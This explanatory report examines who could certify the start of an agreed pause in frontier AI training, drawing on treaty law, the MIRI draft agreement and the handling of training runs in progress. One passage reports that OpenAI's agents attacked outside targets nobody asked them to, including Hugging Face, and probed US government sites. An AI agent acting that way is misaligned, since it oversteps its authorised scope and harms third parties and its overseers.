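# Who can certify the effective start of an agreed pause in frontier AI training

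## What the start of a pause means, and where pause proposals stand

A pause in frontier AI training is an agreement by several developers or states to stop training the most capable AI systems for a time. A company that stops training without an agreement with its rivals is pausing unilaterally. The idea of a pause became widely known in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop for at least six months. It returned in 2026, as the leading companies began using their own models to build the next ones. Any joint pause needs a date when it becomes binding. If the parties distrust each other, they also need a certifier, a body whose statement on the start they have agreed to accept.

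### Three meanings of "start"

Suppose two developers, A and B, agree to pause "from 1 March". A stops its training run that day. B lets a nearly complete run finish and shuts it down on 4 March. Inspectors reach both companies in June and find no prohibited training.

A lawyer would say this pause began on 1 March, because both companies had promised to stop then. An engineer at B would say 4 March. The inspectors saw the machines in June and cannot vouch first-hand for anything earlier. All of them are right, because they are referring to different events.

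The legal start, which is the lawyer's date, is when the obligation to pause begins to bind a party. The operational stop, which is the engineer's, is when the covered training ceases, and each developer has its own. The certified start is the date the certifier declares as the start after making the checks the agreement requires.

That last condition leaves the drafters several options. They could have the inspectors work back from records and declare when each company stopped. They could ask only whether training had ceased on the day of the visit, which is easier to establish but wouldn't show whether anyone was training in March. Or they could provide that nobody is bound until the certifier confirms that everyone has stopped. The legal start and the certified start would then both fall in June, and B would have broken no promise by training until 4 March. Such a clause protects a developer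 from being bound while its rival continues training, but it also leaves both free to train until the inspectors come.

### What training is, and how to measure it

The kind of AI model at issue is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. A training run is a computation that adjusts these parameters. "Frontier" models are those among the most capable, so which models count as frontier changes every few months.

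In pretraining, a model acquires its general abilities by learning to predict a huge body of text and other data. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) describes this as the most expensive and time-consuming stage of training. Much of the post-training that follows is reinforcement learning, in which the developer has the model attempt tasks and adjusts its parameters to favour what succeeded. If an agreement covers only pretraining, a developer could honestly report a stop while still improving its model through post-training. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made a similar distinction when it postponed pretraining its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 but continued smaller research.

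The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic steps it takes, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Engineers often measure clusters in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second in a number format common in training, and a real run might achieve 40 per cent of that. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents does about 4 × 10^19 operations a second, or 3.5 × 10^24 a day. If B owned such a cluster, its three extra days would add roughly 10^25 FLOP to its model's training.

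Three days is still a small part of a frontier run. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, members of a research group that studied a global pause estimate that going well beyond current models would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. A developer that used the whole gap between March and June could make much more progress than one that overran by a weekend.

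### What depends on the date

The date decides which acts are breaches, which models are lawful and when a fixed-length pause runs out. Say the agreement between A and B lasts six months, forbids training from the start, bans any model finished after the start, and makes the certifier's date final for all these purposes. The same facts then come out in three ways:

| Start that the certifier declares | B's training up to 4 March | The model B finished on 4 March | End of the pause |
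|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Breach | Prohibited | 1 September |
| 4 March | Lawful | Lawful | 4 September |
| 15 June | Lawful, like any other training before that day | Lawful | 15 December |

In the bottom row, A is at a disadvantage. It stopped on 1 March as promised but gets no credit for the fifteen weeks before the certified start, so its six-month pause lasts nine and a half months, while B keeps a finished model.

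Drafters can loosen some of these links. They can set a separate cut-off date, possibly earlier than the legal start, that determines which models and training runs are permitted, whatever the certifier later finds. They can also call for a baseline, a declared and checked inventory of chips, data centres, models and training runs at the start, against which inspectors judge later conduct. But if inspectors draw up the baseline in June, someone still has to establish how it relates to conditions in March.

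How much a few weeks matter depends on how close the competitors are. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called his company's delay of at least six weeks "substantial". In an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, he reasoned that US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If he is right, a three-month uncertainty in the start date is about as long as one US company's lead over another.

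### Pause proposals at the end of 2026

As of 5 December 2026, no group of developers or states has agreed to a joint pause, and who would certify the start of one is an open question. Much of the public debate has been about "pacing", a looser idea.

By late July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace automated AI development deliberately, which they wrote that the world lacks today. They wanted the ability to slow down but, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, did not call for a stop or a pause. They also did not agree on the tools. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing extremely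 difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines pacing as moderating the time at which AIs above a specified capability level are developed within a jurisdiction. Such a rule has a legal start but may have no operational stop, because training can continue at a slower rate. Its certifier would have to measure how fast training is proceeding rather than confirm that it has stopped.

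On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for a slower pace, and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed it or its direction, all within nine hours, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). The essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), gave two reasons: AI was speeding up its own development, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting model training. Altman also said that it does not mean stopping, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. Amodei ranked possible international agreements in order of increasing difficulty, from a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, through testing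 before release and a speed limit on self-improving AI, to a full "pause".

By November, Amodei was blunter, calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that it is possible to build AI safely. If Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, he said, it would stop. He asked Congress for speed limits and mandatory testing instead.

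Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, had raised the China objection on 8 September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress, a think tank, quotes him in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) and observes that his objection rests on a prediction about China, so Chinese cooperation could change the answer. He is also objecting to the US pausing alone, a worry that a joint pause with a credible certifier is meant to remove, though only if China accepts the certifier too.

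Others think a pause is both possible and wise. Researchers writing in Mint believe one could last a decade or more if states halted production of chips capable of training, since a handful of suppliers control the critical steps. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. Drafts of such a deal already exist, including the superintelligence agreement by Scher and colleagues. Lifland and Amodei disagree most over how long safety work will take. Lifland expects it to take many years, far longer than the American lead, so he thinks a deal with China is probably unavoidable. The two camps partly address different questions about feasibility. The chip argument concerns whether states could enforce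 a pause, while Bessent doubts that they would ever agree to one.

Washington and Beijing have reached only modest agreements on AI. In the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites*, an Associated Press reporter wrote that President Trump had agreed with President Xi Jinping, at their September summit in Washington, to share information on AI dangers and coordinate efforts to keep the technology safe. The White House fact sheet, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), is narrower and describes a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for reporting incidents. When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, they agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military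 SI* reports that the public knows of this only because Bessent described it on television, and that no written statement from the talks included it. An outside body has no text or date to certify in an understanding of that kind.

On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for member states to develop a global framework for managing AI risk within a year, with "independent and credible oversight", according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. He did not ask for a halt in training. If states created such an oversight body, it would be an obvious candidate to certify the start of a pause, but so far Guterres has only called for one.

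American companies have made some commitments with deadlines. On 29 September, six of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI). The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* lists four voluntary commitments: internal controls, an internal team to oversee them, outside assessment and reports to the board. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials and companies added deadlines on 3 December, including one to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by the end of December. The accord contains no promise to stop training, so these auditors will have no start of a pause to certify.

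Companies that wanted to go further on their own would face obstacles under competition law. According to the Center for AI Safety, a plaintiff has already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google, alleging that they unlawfully agreed to slow the improvement of their products. Amodei has said the government would need to issue a narrow waiver for safety talks among competitors.

In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence on 23 September (Roll Call, *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). The bill would also make companies suspend advanced AI development until regulators set safety requirements (TechRadar, *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*). Sanders plans to revive it in January. A statute can set its own legal start and assign a domestic agency to check it, but it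 could not bind a laboratory in China. Democrats will control the new Congress, though Trump resists anything that might hinder the industry, AP reported on 4 December (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026).

Access may prove harder to settle than any of this, because a certifier would have to get inside the laboratories of both countries. Asked after the September summit about working with China, Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that he was "not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. A few weeks earlier, a post from China's state broadcaster, which the Center for American Progress cites in translation, had said that before any talks Washington should prove that any rules bind its own companies and should subject them to third-party audits. Both remarks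 concern American AI, and neither addresses how a certifier would get access to a laboratory in China.

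## How a treaty gets its legal start date, and what a depositary certifies

If the United States and China agreed to a pause, they could fix the day it became binding by following a standard legal procedure, most of which is set out in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). The Convention covers written agreements between states under international law, so developers A and B could not use it for a deal between themselves, which would be a private contract at most. China has joined the Convention. The United States signed it but never ratified it, though American officials treat much of it as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty.

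### From signature to entry into force

Negotiators first adopt a text, and governments sign it. Signing most treaties does not yet commit a state to comply. Each state then obtains the approval its constitution requires, often a legislative vote, and deposits a document confirming its consent, usually an instrument of ratification. A state that missed the signing can accede later, with the same effect. These documents go to the depositary, the state or official that keeps the treaty's papers. The UN Secretary-General is the depositary for more than 500 treaties. According to the UN handbook for treaty drafters, *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties* (2003), he counts a state's consent from the day it deposits the document.

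One state's consent rarely brings a treaty into force. Under Article 24 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty enters into force in the way and on the date that its text sets or the negotiating states agree. Without such a provision or agreement, it enters into force once every negotiating state has consented to be bound. According to the handbook, no treaty deposited with the Secretary-General has ever entered into force this way, because it is so hard to get every negotiating state to join. Article 24 also makes the clauses on consent, entry into force and the depositary apply from the day negotiators adopt the text, because otherwise nobody would have authority to bring the treaty into force.

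Years can pass between signature and entry into force, and a developer would have good reason to train as much as it could in that time. Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties only weakly restrains this. A state that has signed must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose before it takes effect, until the state makes clear that it will not join. A state that has ratified has the same duty while it waits for the treaty to take effect, as long as the wait is not unduly long. If the purpose of a pause were to prevent superintelligence, building one in the interval would plainly defeat it. The same argument would be much harder to make against one more ordinary training run, because the negotiators chose a later date knowing that training would continue until then.

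Under Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, states can agree to apply all or part of a treaty provisionally before it enters into force. In 1994, states rewrote the deep-sea mining rules in the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea and applied the new agreement provisionally from 16 November. Provisional application covered every state that had consented to the agreement's adoption in the General Assembly, unless that state opted out in writing. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines let each state declare, when ratifying, that it would observe the central ban immediately.

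A pause treaty could use either method to legally require training to stop on the day of signature, while legislatures were still debating. But unless the treaty rules this out, a state could end provisional application at any time, and within a day, by notifying the depositary. A full party normally has to follow the treaty's withdrawal clause, which often requires months of notice.

### How drafters fix the date

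Most treaties use one of a few formulas, sometimes in combination.

| Formula | Example | Condition for entry into force |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | 1949 agreement on provisionally applying draft road-customs conventions | None beyond the arrival of 1 January 1950 |
| Number of states | Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, 2003 | 40 ratifications or equivalent, then a wait until the 90th day |
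| Named states | Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 1996 | Ratification by all 44 states in Annex 2, then 180 days |
| Date with conditions | Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances, 1987 | 1 January 1989, if at least 11 parties with two-thirds of 1986 consumption had joined; otherwise the 90th day after they had |
| Exchange of notes | Five-year extension of the US–Russian New START nuclear treaty, 2021 | Each government notifies the other that its domestic procedures are complete |

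A fixed date is the easiest for everyone to plan around, but drafters seldom use one alone because they cannot be sure the necessary states will consent in time. Starting a pause once a set number of states have consented would work badly. Forty countries without a frontier developer could bring it into force, or it could start for the United States while China was still deciding.

Requiring ratification by named, indispensable states solves that problem but gives each of them a veto. The test ban treaty cannot enter into force until 44 listed states ratify it. These are the states that took part in the 1996 session of the Conference on Disarmament and had nuclear research or power reactors. Thirty years later the condition is still unmet, and the United States and China are among the listed states that have not ratified. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers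 a deal signed by the NATO states and China. If its text required all 33 of them to ratify, it could not start until the slowest legislature had approved it. Finke recommends limits that last for a fixed period and a new organisation, set up at the start, to decide what conditions should follow. A late start would therefore delay both the limits and the organisation meant to work out how to relax them.

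Drafters could instead follow the Montreal Protocol and base the threshold on shares of an industry. A pause might start once states holding, say, 90 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity had joined. That would keep small countries from delaying it, but somebody would have to measure the capacity, and governments do not publish complete figures.

An exchange of notes avoids most of these difficulties when only two states matter. It needs no depositary, because each government receives the other's consent directly. The governments can also specify in the notes that the agreement takes effect as soon as the second note arrives.

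That speed is valuable, because most treaties include a waiting period. The United Nations handbook gives a range of thirty days to twelve months, which allows states time to pass laws and the depositary time to notify everyone. In a pause, the wait would also give developers time to train. In 90 days, B's cluster from the earlier example could lawfully do about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, thirty times as much as in its three-day overrun. A shorter wait is safer in this respect, but inspectors need to know the date in advance so that they can be at the data centres on the opening day.

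### Late joiners and earlier conduct

A treaty can start on different days for different states. Under Article 24, a state that consents after the treaty has entered into force is bound from the day it consents, unless the treaty sets another rule, as most do. The Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court, takes effect for a late joiner on the first day of the month after the 60th day following its deposit. If a pause treaty with the same clause were already in force when China deposited its ratification on 10 March, the 60th day would be 9 May and the pause would bind China from 1 June. Until then, Chinese developers could lawfully continue training that the treaty already prohibited for American developers.

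Under Article 28, a treaty does not bind a state in relation to acts that took place, or situations that ended, before the treaty's start date for that state, unless the parties intended otherwise. Finishing a model in April would therefore be a breach if the laboratory were American, but not if it were Chinese. Article 28 would not exempt a run still in progress on 1 June, because that situation would not have ended.

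Drafters who dislike this result can set one cut-off date for all parties. Treaties often refer to dates before they existed. The Montreal Protocol used 1986 consumption as a baseline, the Kyoto Protocol on climate change used 1990 emissions, and the 1951 Refugee Convention originally covered people affected by events before 1 January 1951. A pause treaty could likewise forbid every party to operate any model above a certain size trained after the cut-off date, whenever that party joined. Article 28 does not prevent this, because the late joiner would be accepting a limit on what it does with the model from June onwards rather than answering for its training in April.

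### What the depositary's notice proves

Under Articles 76 and 77, a depositary may be one or more states, an international organisation or the organisation's chief officer, and must act impartially. It receives each state's document, checks that it is in proper form, tells the other states about it and informs them when enough consents have arrived. Under Article 78, a notice sent through the depositary counts as made by the sending state when the depositary receives it, but another state counts as having received it only when the depositary has informed that state of it.

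In a recent case, the United Nations announced that on 21 August 2025 a convention on court-ordered sales of ships had met its conditions for entry into force. The convention took effect 180 days later, on 17 February 2026. The UN could tell shipowners and courts that enough states had consented, and when the convention would start, without visiting any ports.

For a pause, the same notice would establish the legal start date but not whether or when training stopped. A depositary could correctly announce that the obligation began on 1 March while every laboratory was still training.

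A depositary occasionally has to look beyond the paperwork. To enter into force, the Montreal Protocol needed parties representing two-thirds of "estimated global consumption" of the controlled chemicals, but it did not define the phrase. The Secretary-General had received enough documents before 1 January 1989 but issued no notice until he had confirmation that the parties met the requirement. The confirmation came in time for the protocol to start on schedule, but it rested on information from the parties themselves, which would not reassure rivals who had agreed to a pause.

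A clause that binds nobody until a certifier confirms the halt, like the one in the example of A and B, would have some precedents. The founding statutes of an international centre for genetic engineering took effect only after at least 24 states had ratified them, satisfied themselves that the centre had enough money, and notified the depositary. In a pause treaty, the parties could notify the depositary that they were satisfied training had stopped, or a certifier could do so for them. The depositary would only receive these statements, so somebody else would have to check whether they were true.

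The UN would probably insist on that division of labour. Its lawyers discourage negotiators from giving the Secretary-General new duties that do not fit his role as depositary. When a 1998 agreement on vehicle standards called for notices about two technical registers, the lawyers decided that handling them was administrative work for another part of the organisation.

A state may also think the depositary has the date wrong. Clauses that refer to a proportion leave the most room for honest disagreement. Amendments to the Convention against Torture need acceptance by two-thirds of the parties, but the text does not specify whether to count the parties at the time of adoption or at the time of acceptance. If a treaty had 90 parties at adoption and 120 some years later, the threshold could be 60 or 80, and the two readings could produce start dates years apart. A pause clause based on shares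 of computing capacity would have the same problem, since those shares change every month.

When such a difference arises, Article 77 requires the depositary to raise it with the signatory and contracting states or, where appropriate, the competent organ of the international organisation concerned. The depositary cannot impose its own reading. Its notice is good evidence of the date, but a state that rejects it must settle the matter with the other parties through whatever procedure the treaty contains.

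### The MIRI draft and its missing clause

The most detailed public draft of a treaty to halt frontier AI leaves its start date open. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out its fifteen articles, with commentary, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, move almost all AI chips into monitored facilities and restrict research that could lead to superintelligence. An Executive Council, at first just those two countries, would govern the coalition and oversee a technical body.

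Several provisions count from entry into force:

- Each party has 120 days to locate its larger chip clusters, bring them into declared facilities and submit a register of them.
- Any further training of a model created before that date counts as post-training, which has a lower limit.
- The first review conference takes place three years after it.

An appendix adds a timetable for finding chips. Monitoring of clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents begins on Day 1, and staff go to the major data centres to prevent chip smuggling. Monitoring extends to clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents by Day 10 and to those above 100 by Day 100.

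Yet neither the articles nor the appendices contain a clause on signature, ratification, a depositary or entry into force. Scher and colleagues do specify that amendments take effect when the Executive Council reaches consensus, and that a party that wants to leave must give the technical body twelve months' notice. They present the text as an illustration and leave many details to negotiators, so the gap is forgivable, but without a Day 1 none of the deadlines can start.

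If states signed the draft as it stands and agreed nothing else, the fallback in Article 24 would apply. If only the United States and China negotiated the agreement, it would start when the second of them consented, which is probably what its drafters would want. But any one of fifty negotiating states could delay its start indefinitely by withholding consent.

The technical body could not easily serve as depositary for the start, because states need someone to receive their consents before the agreement creates that body. The UN Secretary-General is not an automatic choice either. He normally accepts treaties of worldwide interest that the General Assembly or a UN conference has adopted, and he refuses to share the role. The United States and China could act as joint depositaries, as Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States did for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Cold War negotiators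 used joint depositaries when they wanted every country to join a treaty but did not all recognise the same governments.

That history is relevant to Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips and which Beijing does not recognize as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could declare itself bound by the agreement's principles and accept inspections, much as it does for nuclear material. Its commitment would have a separate start date and would not count toward the depositary's tally of state consents.

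The wording also creates a problem for states that join late. The 120 days run from "the Agreement entering into force", with no separate period for each party. Under a literal reading, a state that joined in the second year would have missed the deadline before it became a member. Founding parties might also struggle to meet the deadline, because the 120-day rule covers every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, while the appendix allows about two years to track down those between 16 and 100. Scher and colleagues also expect that governments would divide the material among several agreements, in which case each would need its own start date. The training ban might then take effect before anyone had to declare their chips.

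Ordinary treaty language could fix most of this. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, which does not limit training, uses a conventional clause under which it takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed since five signatories, at least three of them Council members, consented to it. The Council's Secretary General is the depositary, and parties that join later also wait three months. For a pause, the drafters would do better to require consent from the United States and China by name, cut the wait to days and give each later party its own 120-day period.

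### Why a declaration has a date but no depositary

Scher and colleagues expect states to take other steps before a treaty. In their hypothetical six-stage sequence, the American and Chinese leaders first issue a joint declaration on responsible AI, promising among other things not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The binding agreement comes in the fourth stage.

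Such a declaration is dated either the day the leaders issue it or another day they name in it. It has no legal start in the sense used here, because the governments do not intend to bind themselves under international law. No legislature has to ratify it and no state deposits its consent, so a depositary has nothing to count. A foreign ministry might keep a list of governments that endorse the text, but the list would record only political support.

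Leaders who wanted to halt training quickly might prefer this route, since they could announce a pause and order it to begin the same day. They could also name an outside body to check that training had stopped, because a government can give inspectors permission to enter a data centre without a treaty.

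## What has to stop on the date: training runs already under way

A treaty or declaration can set an exact time for a pause to start, but developers will have training runs at every stage of completion at that moment. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, finds that training time for frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It calculates that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because a developer that started later could use better chips and methods. If the trend continues, frontier runs will reach nine months around 2027, so almost any start date would fall partway through some companies' runs.

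### Why a run has no single end

A training run consists of many thousands of steps. In each step, software feeds the model a batch of data and adjusts the parameters slightly. Every so often the software saves a checkpoint, a copy of everything it needs to resume the run later. According to *MoFa* (2025), which models the performance of large training jobs, a checkpoint contains the parameters, the state of the optimiser (the procedure that works out each adjustment) and the seeds of the random-number generators.

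Engineers can stop a training run and resume it from a saved checkpoint, almost where it left off. They do so all the time, because hardware fails. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites Meta's experience of a hardware failure roughly every 2.78 hours on 16,000 chips. It also counts 28 "runs" in a ten-day ByteDance job on 1,000 chips, because it treats each restart as a new run. Across all the company's training jobs, engineers deliberately restarted training 9,582 times in three months to change code or data.

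A clause that prohibited "new training runs" from 1 March would therefore be ambiguous on the first night. Suppose a chip in B's cluster fails at 23:50 on 28 February and the software restarts the job at 00:10. By ByteDance's way of counting, B has begun a prohibited run, though most people would say it has continued an old one.

The boundaries between stages are no clearer. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes in unusual detail how the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence trained six open models. The team pretrained the largest in two phases. Between phases, it kept the parameters but discarded the optimiser's state, changed the mix of data and reset the step counter to one. Each phase took roughly 10^24 FLOP (author's arithmetic), using the common rule of thumb that training takes six operations per active parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word).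 If an agreement limited each run to slightly more than that, the two phases would comply if counted as separate runs, but would use about twice the limit if counted as one.

The team also rewound this model's pretraining 40 times to earlier checkpoints, once by more than 4,200 steps, usually because the model's error rate had jumped. A meter on the chips would count the discarded work, but a calculation based on the finished model's history would leave it out.

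Pretraining was followed by four stages of "mid-training" on longer and more carefully chosen material, then 13.3 days of post-training. The team trained five specialist versions of the model by reinforcement learning, merged them, tested the result and trained it again to fix the weaknesses revealed by the tests. Two of the smaller models needed a further stage because long training had made them prone to repeating themselves. A developer can repeat this cycle for as long as it finds weaknesses to fix, so post-training ends when the developer decides that the model is good enough. There were also gaps between stages while the team prepared data or waited for machines. An inspector who arrived during one of these gaps would have found no training of that model under way, even though the team intended to resume.

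Most of a company's research may also continue after the main run stops. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, point out that companies also use computing power for experiments, generating artificial training data and models they never release. If the agreement covered only the run for B's next model, B could move the same chips to experiments for the model after that.

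Drafters could avoid some of these arguments by prohibiting any computation that adjusts a covered model's parameters, whatever the developer calls it. They would still have to decide how to treat merging, which combines model files that already exist. The K2 Team began mid-training from an average of its last four pretraining checkpoints, and it merged its five specialist models in a few minutes. If only training were prohibited, B could stop training on 1 March and average its saved checkpoints into a better model on 2 March.

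### Four ways to treat a run in progress

Suppose A and B each planned a 100-day training run. On 1 March, A has completed 10 days and B has completed 90.

If the agreement orders both to halt at once, neither loses much work, since each can save a checkpoint before shutting down. Inspectors also only have to check that training has stopped. But B keeps a nearly finished model, while A keeps very little. B may not even need the last ten days. Many developers now hold the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model, constant for most of a run and lower it only at the end. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), an account of training a small Tamil language model, notes that a developer using this method need not fix the length of the run in advance and can finish any checkpoint from the constant stage by lowering the rate over a short final stage. In that project the final stage took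 6.5 billion of 50 billion tokens. B would thus hold a nearly usable model throughout the pause and could finish it quickly if it broke the agreement.

Letting each developer finish its current run at a declared size wastes less money. B would be done in ten days, and A in ninety, which is half of a six-month pause. Developers would stop at different times, and the certifier would have to follow each run to its end. This rule also rewards exaggeration, because a company that expected the pause could declare a 200-day run the week before. The certifier could ask for earlier planning documents, but they would be little help if the developer had never fixed a length.

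A third possibility is for each developer to halt its run and hand its saved checkpoints to the certifier, which keeps them sealed until the pause ends and then returns them. B keeps its lead but can't use the unfinished model during the pause. However, inspectors could seal everything B showed them and still miss a copy on another disk. The K2 Team saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps, usually kept one in every 5,000 steps for longer, and uploaded copies to Amazon's cloud storage. On the Tamil project, a separate machine fetched the newest checkpoint about every two hours.

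*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a technical seal called model locking. The chips encrypt a model's parameters during training, and an outside body holds the key needed to use the model elsewhere. The paper cites an estimate that this needs one to five more years of research. The design would also have to change to seal a paused training run, because it still lets the developer run the model inside the secured environment. An agreement signed soon would have to rely on developers' word that they had handed over every copy.

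The last option is to exempt runs that began before the pause. That may win over a government whose leading company has just spent billions on one, but it rewards developers for starting runs early. If the agreement sets no minimum amount of training for a run to count as begun, a developer can train its next three models for a few steps each on 28 February and claim the exemption for all three.

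Of the four, halting and sealing are the hardest to exploit, because they don't depend on a declared plan or a claimed starting time that the developer controls. They are also the hardest for B to accept, because B would be giving up a model ten days from completion.

### Has a half-trained model been "created"?

Scher and colleagues never state a rule for runs already in progress, but their MIRI draft contains most of the elements of one. It limits any run to 10^24 FLOP and post-training to 10^23 FLOP, and it requires inspectors to approve any run above 10^22 FLOP.

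The limit on post-training is lower because of models that already exist. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Developers have released many of them for anyone to download, so governments cannot recall them but can stop people from making large improvements. The draft therefore treats any training of an AI "created before this Agreement entered into force" as post-training.

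That works for a finished model. For B's model, which is 90 days into its run, the answer depends on what "created" means. A half-trained model arguably fits the draft's definition of an AI, which covers any computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning or learning. It may perform them badly, but it works. The K2 Team has published 68 successive checkpoints of its largest model, and anyone with the hardware can load them. But the draft defines pretraining as the run by which the parameters are "initially optimized", which B hasn't finished, and in ordinary speech people haven't created something they are still making.

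If B's model has not been created, it also matters whether the 10^24 limit includes training before the start, because the possible answers give very different allowances. The table applies them to B's run and to a much smaller one. B's total assumes 100,000 H100-equivalents running at half their top speed (author's arithmetic).

| How the inspectors read the draft | Small run, with 6 × 10^23 FLOP done | B's run, with 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP done |
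|---|---|---|
| The model exists, so further training is post-training | 10^23 more | 10^23 more |
| The model does not yet exist, and the whole run counts | 4 × 10^23 more | Nothing more |
| The model does not yet exist, and only training after the start counts | 10^24 more | 10^24 more |

B cannot finish under any reading, since its last ten days would take about 4 × 10^25 FLOP. Whether the small run can finish depends on which reading is adopted. Oddly, under the stricter treatment of existing models, a developer that has already done 6 × 10^23 FLOP might do better to delete its checkpoint and start again, because it may add only 10^23 FLOP to the existing model but could use the full 10^24 on a new one started the next morning.

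Even so, the first reading best fits the rule's purpose. The lower limit is meant to stop developers from improving powerful models that predate the agreement, and a nearly finished frontier model is more dangerous than most finished ones. Drafters could remove the doubt by changing "an AI created before" the start to "any set of parameters trained before" the start. That wording would also settle the status of mid-training, which doesn't fit neatly into either of the draft's categories. By the same rule of thumb, the K2 Team's mid-training took at least 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP, which would be lawful if it counted as pretraining but almost three times the limit if it counted as post-training.

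A larger gap is that both limits apply to each run rather than to a model's total computation. B could train its existing model in instalments of 9 × 10^22 FLOP and never exceed the post-training limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues warn that limits built into chips could be evaded the same way. They describe a remedy, from earlier work by Petrie and colleagues, in which a secure processor attaches a "receipt" to each intermediate result. Inspectors could trace the receipts back to the model's random starting parameters and add up all the computation that went into the model. The hardware needs several more years of research.

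Until then, the draft relies on human inspectors. Before a run above 10^22 FLOP begins, the developer must submit its code, its data and an estimate of its size, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing. They could refuse B's second instalment. But no developer could have got that approval for a run that began before the agreement existed. The nearest thing to a transitional rule is the one for violations, which requires a party that discovers a run above the limits to report it and halt it, and allows the run to resume only if the technical body agrees. If that rule applied on Day 1, runs already above the limits would have to halt at once. It would be better to write this into the agreement than to leave each government to infer it.

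### An hour and a time zone

Limits this low make the clock important. Take B's cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents again, this time with the exact speed that Scher and colleagues give for one H100, 989 TFLOP/s (trillion operations a second), and 50 per cent utilisation instead of 40. B then performs

100,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.5 ≈ 4.9 × 10^19 FLOP per second.

The rest follows from that rate (author's arithmetic):

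| Running time | Training done | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 34 minutes | 10^23 FLOP | The draft's limit for post-training |
| 5.6 hours | 10^24 FLOP | The draft's limit for any training run |
| 13 hours | 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP | Midnight in Beijing to midnight in Washington |
| 24 hours | 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP | More than four times the limit for any run |

If B trained in a less precise number format, which H100s process about twice as fast, it would reach each total in about half the time. Its operations would still count in full, because the draft counts either the operations performed or their equivalent in the standard format, whichever is higher.

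Suppose the agreement takes effect "on 1 March" and doesn't give an hour. If developers stopped at midnight in their own capitals, an American one would train for 13 hours after a Chinese one had stopped, long enough to use more than twice the draft's limit for an entire run. For a date in summer, the gap would be 12 hours. Many companies also rent data centres abroad, so the parties could argue over whether the deadline is midnight at the company's headquarters, at the data centre or in the capital of the state responsible.

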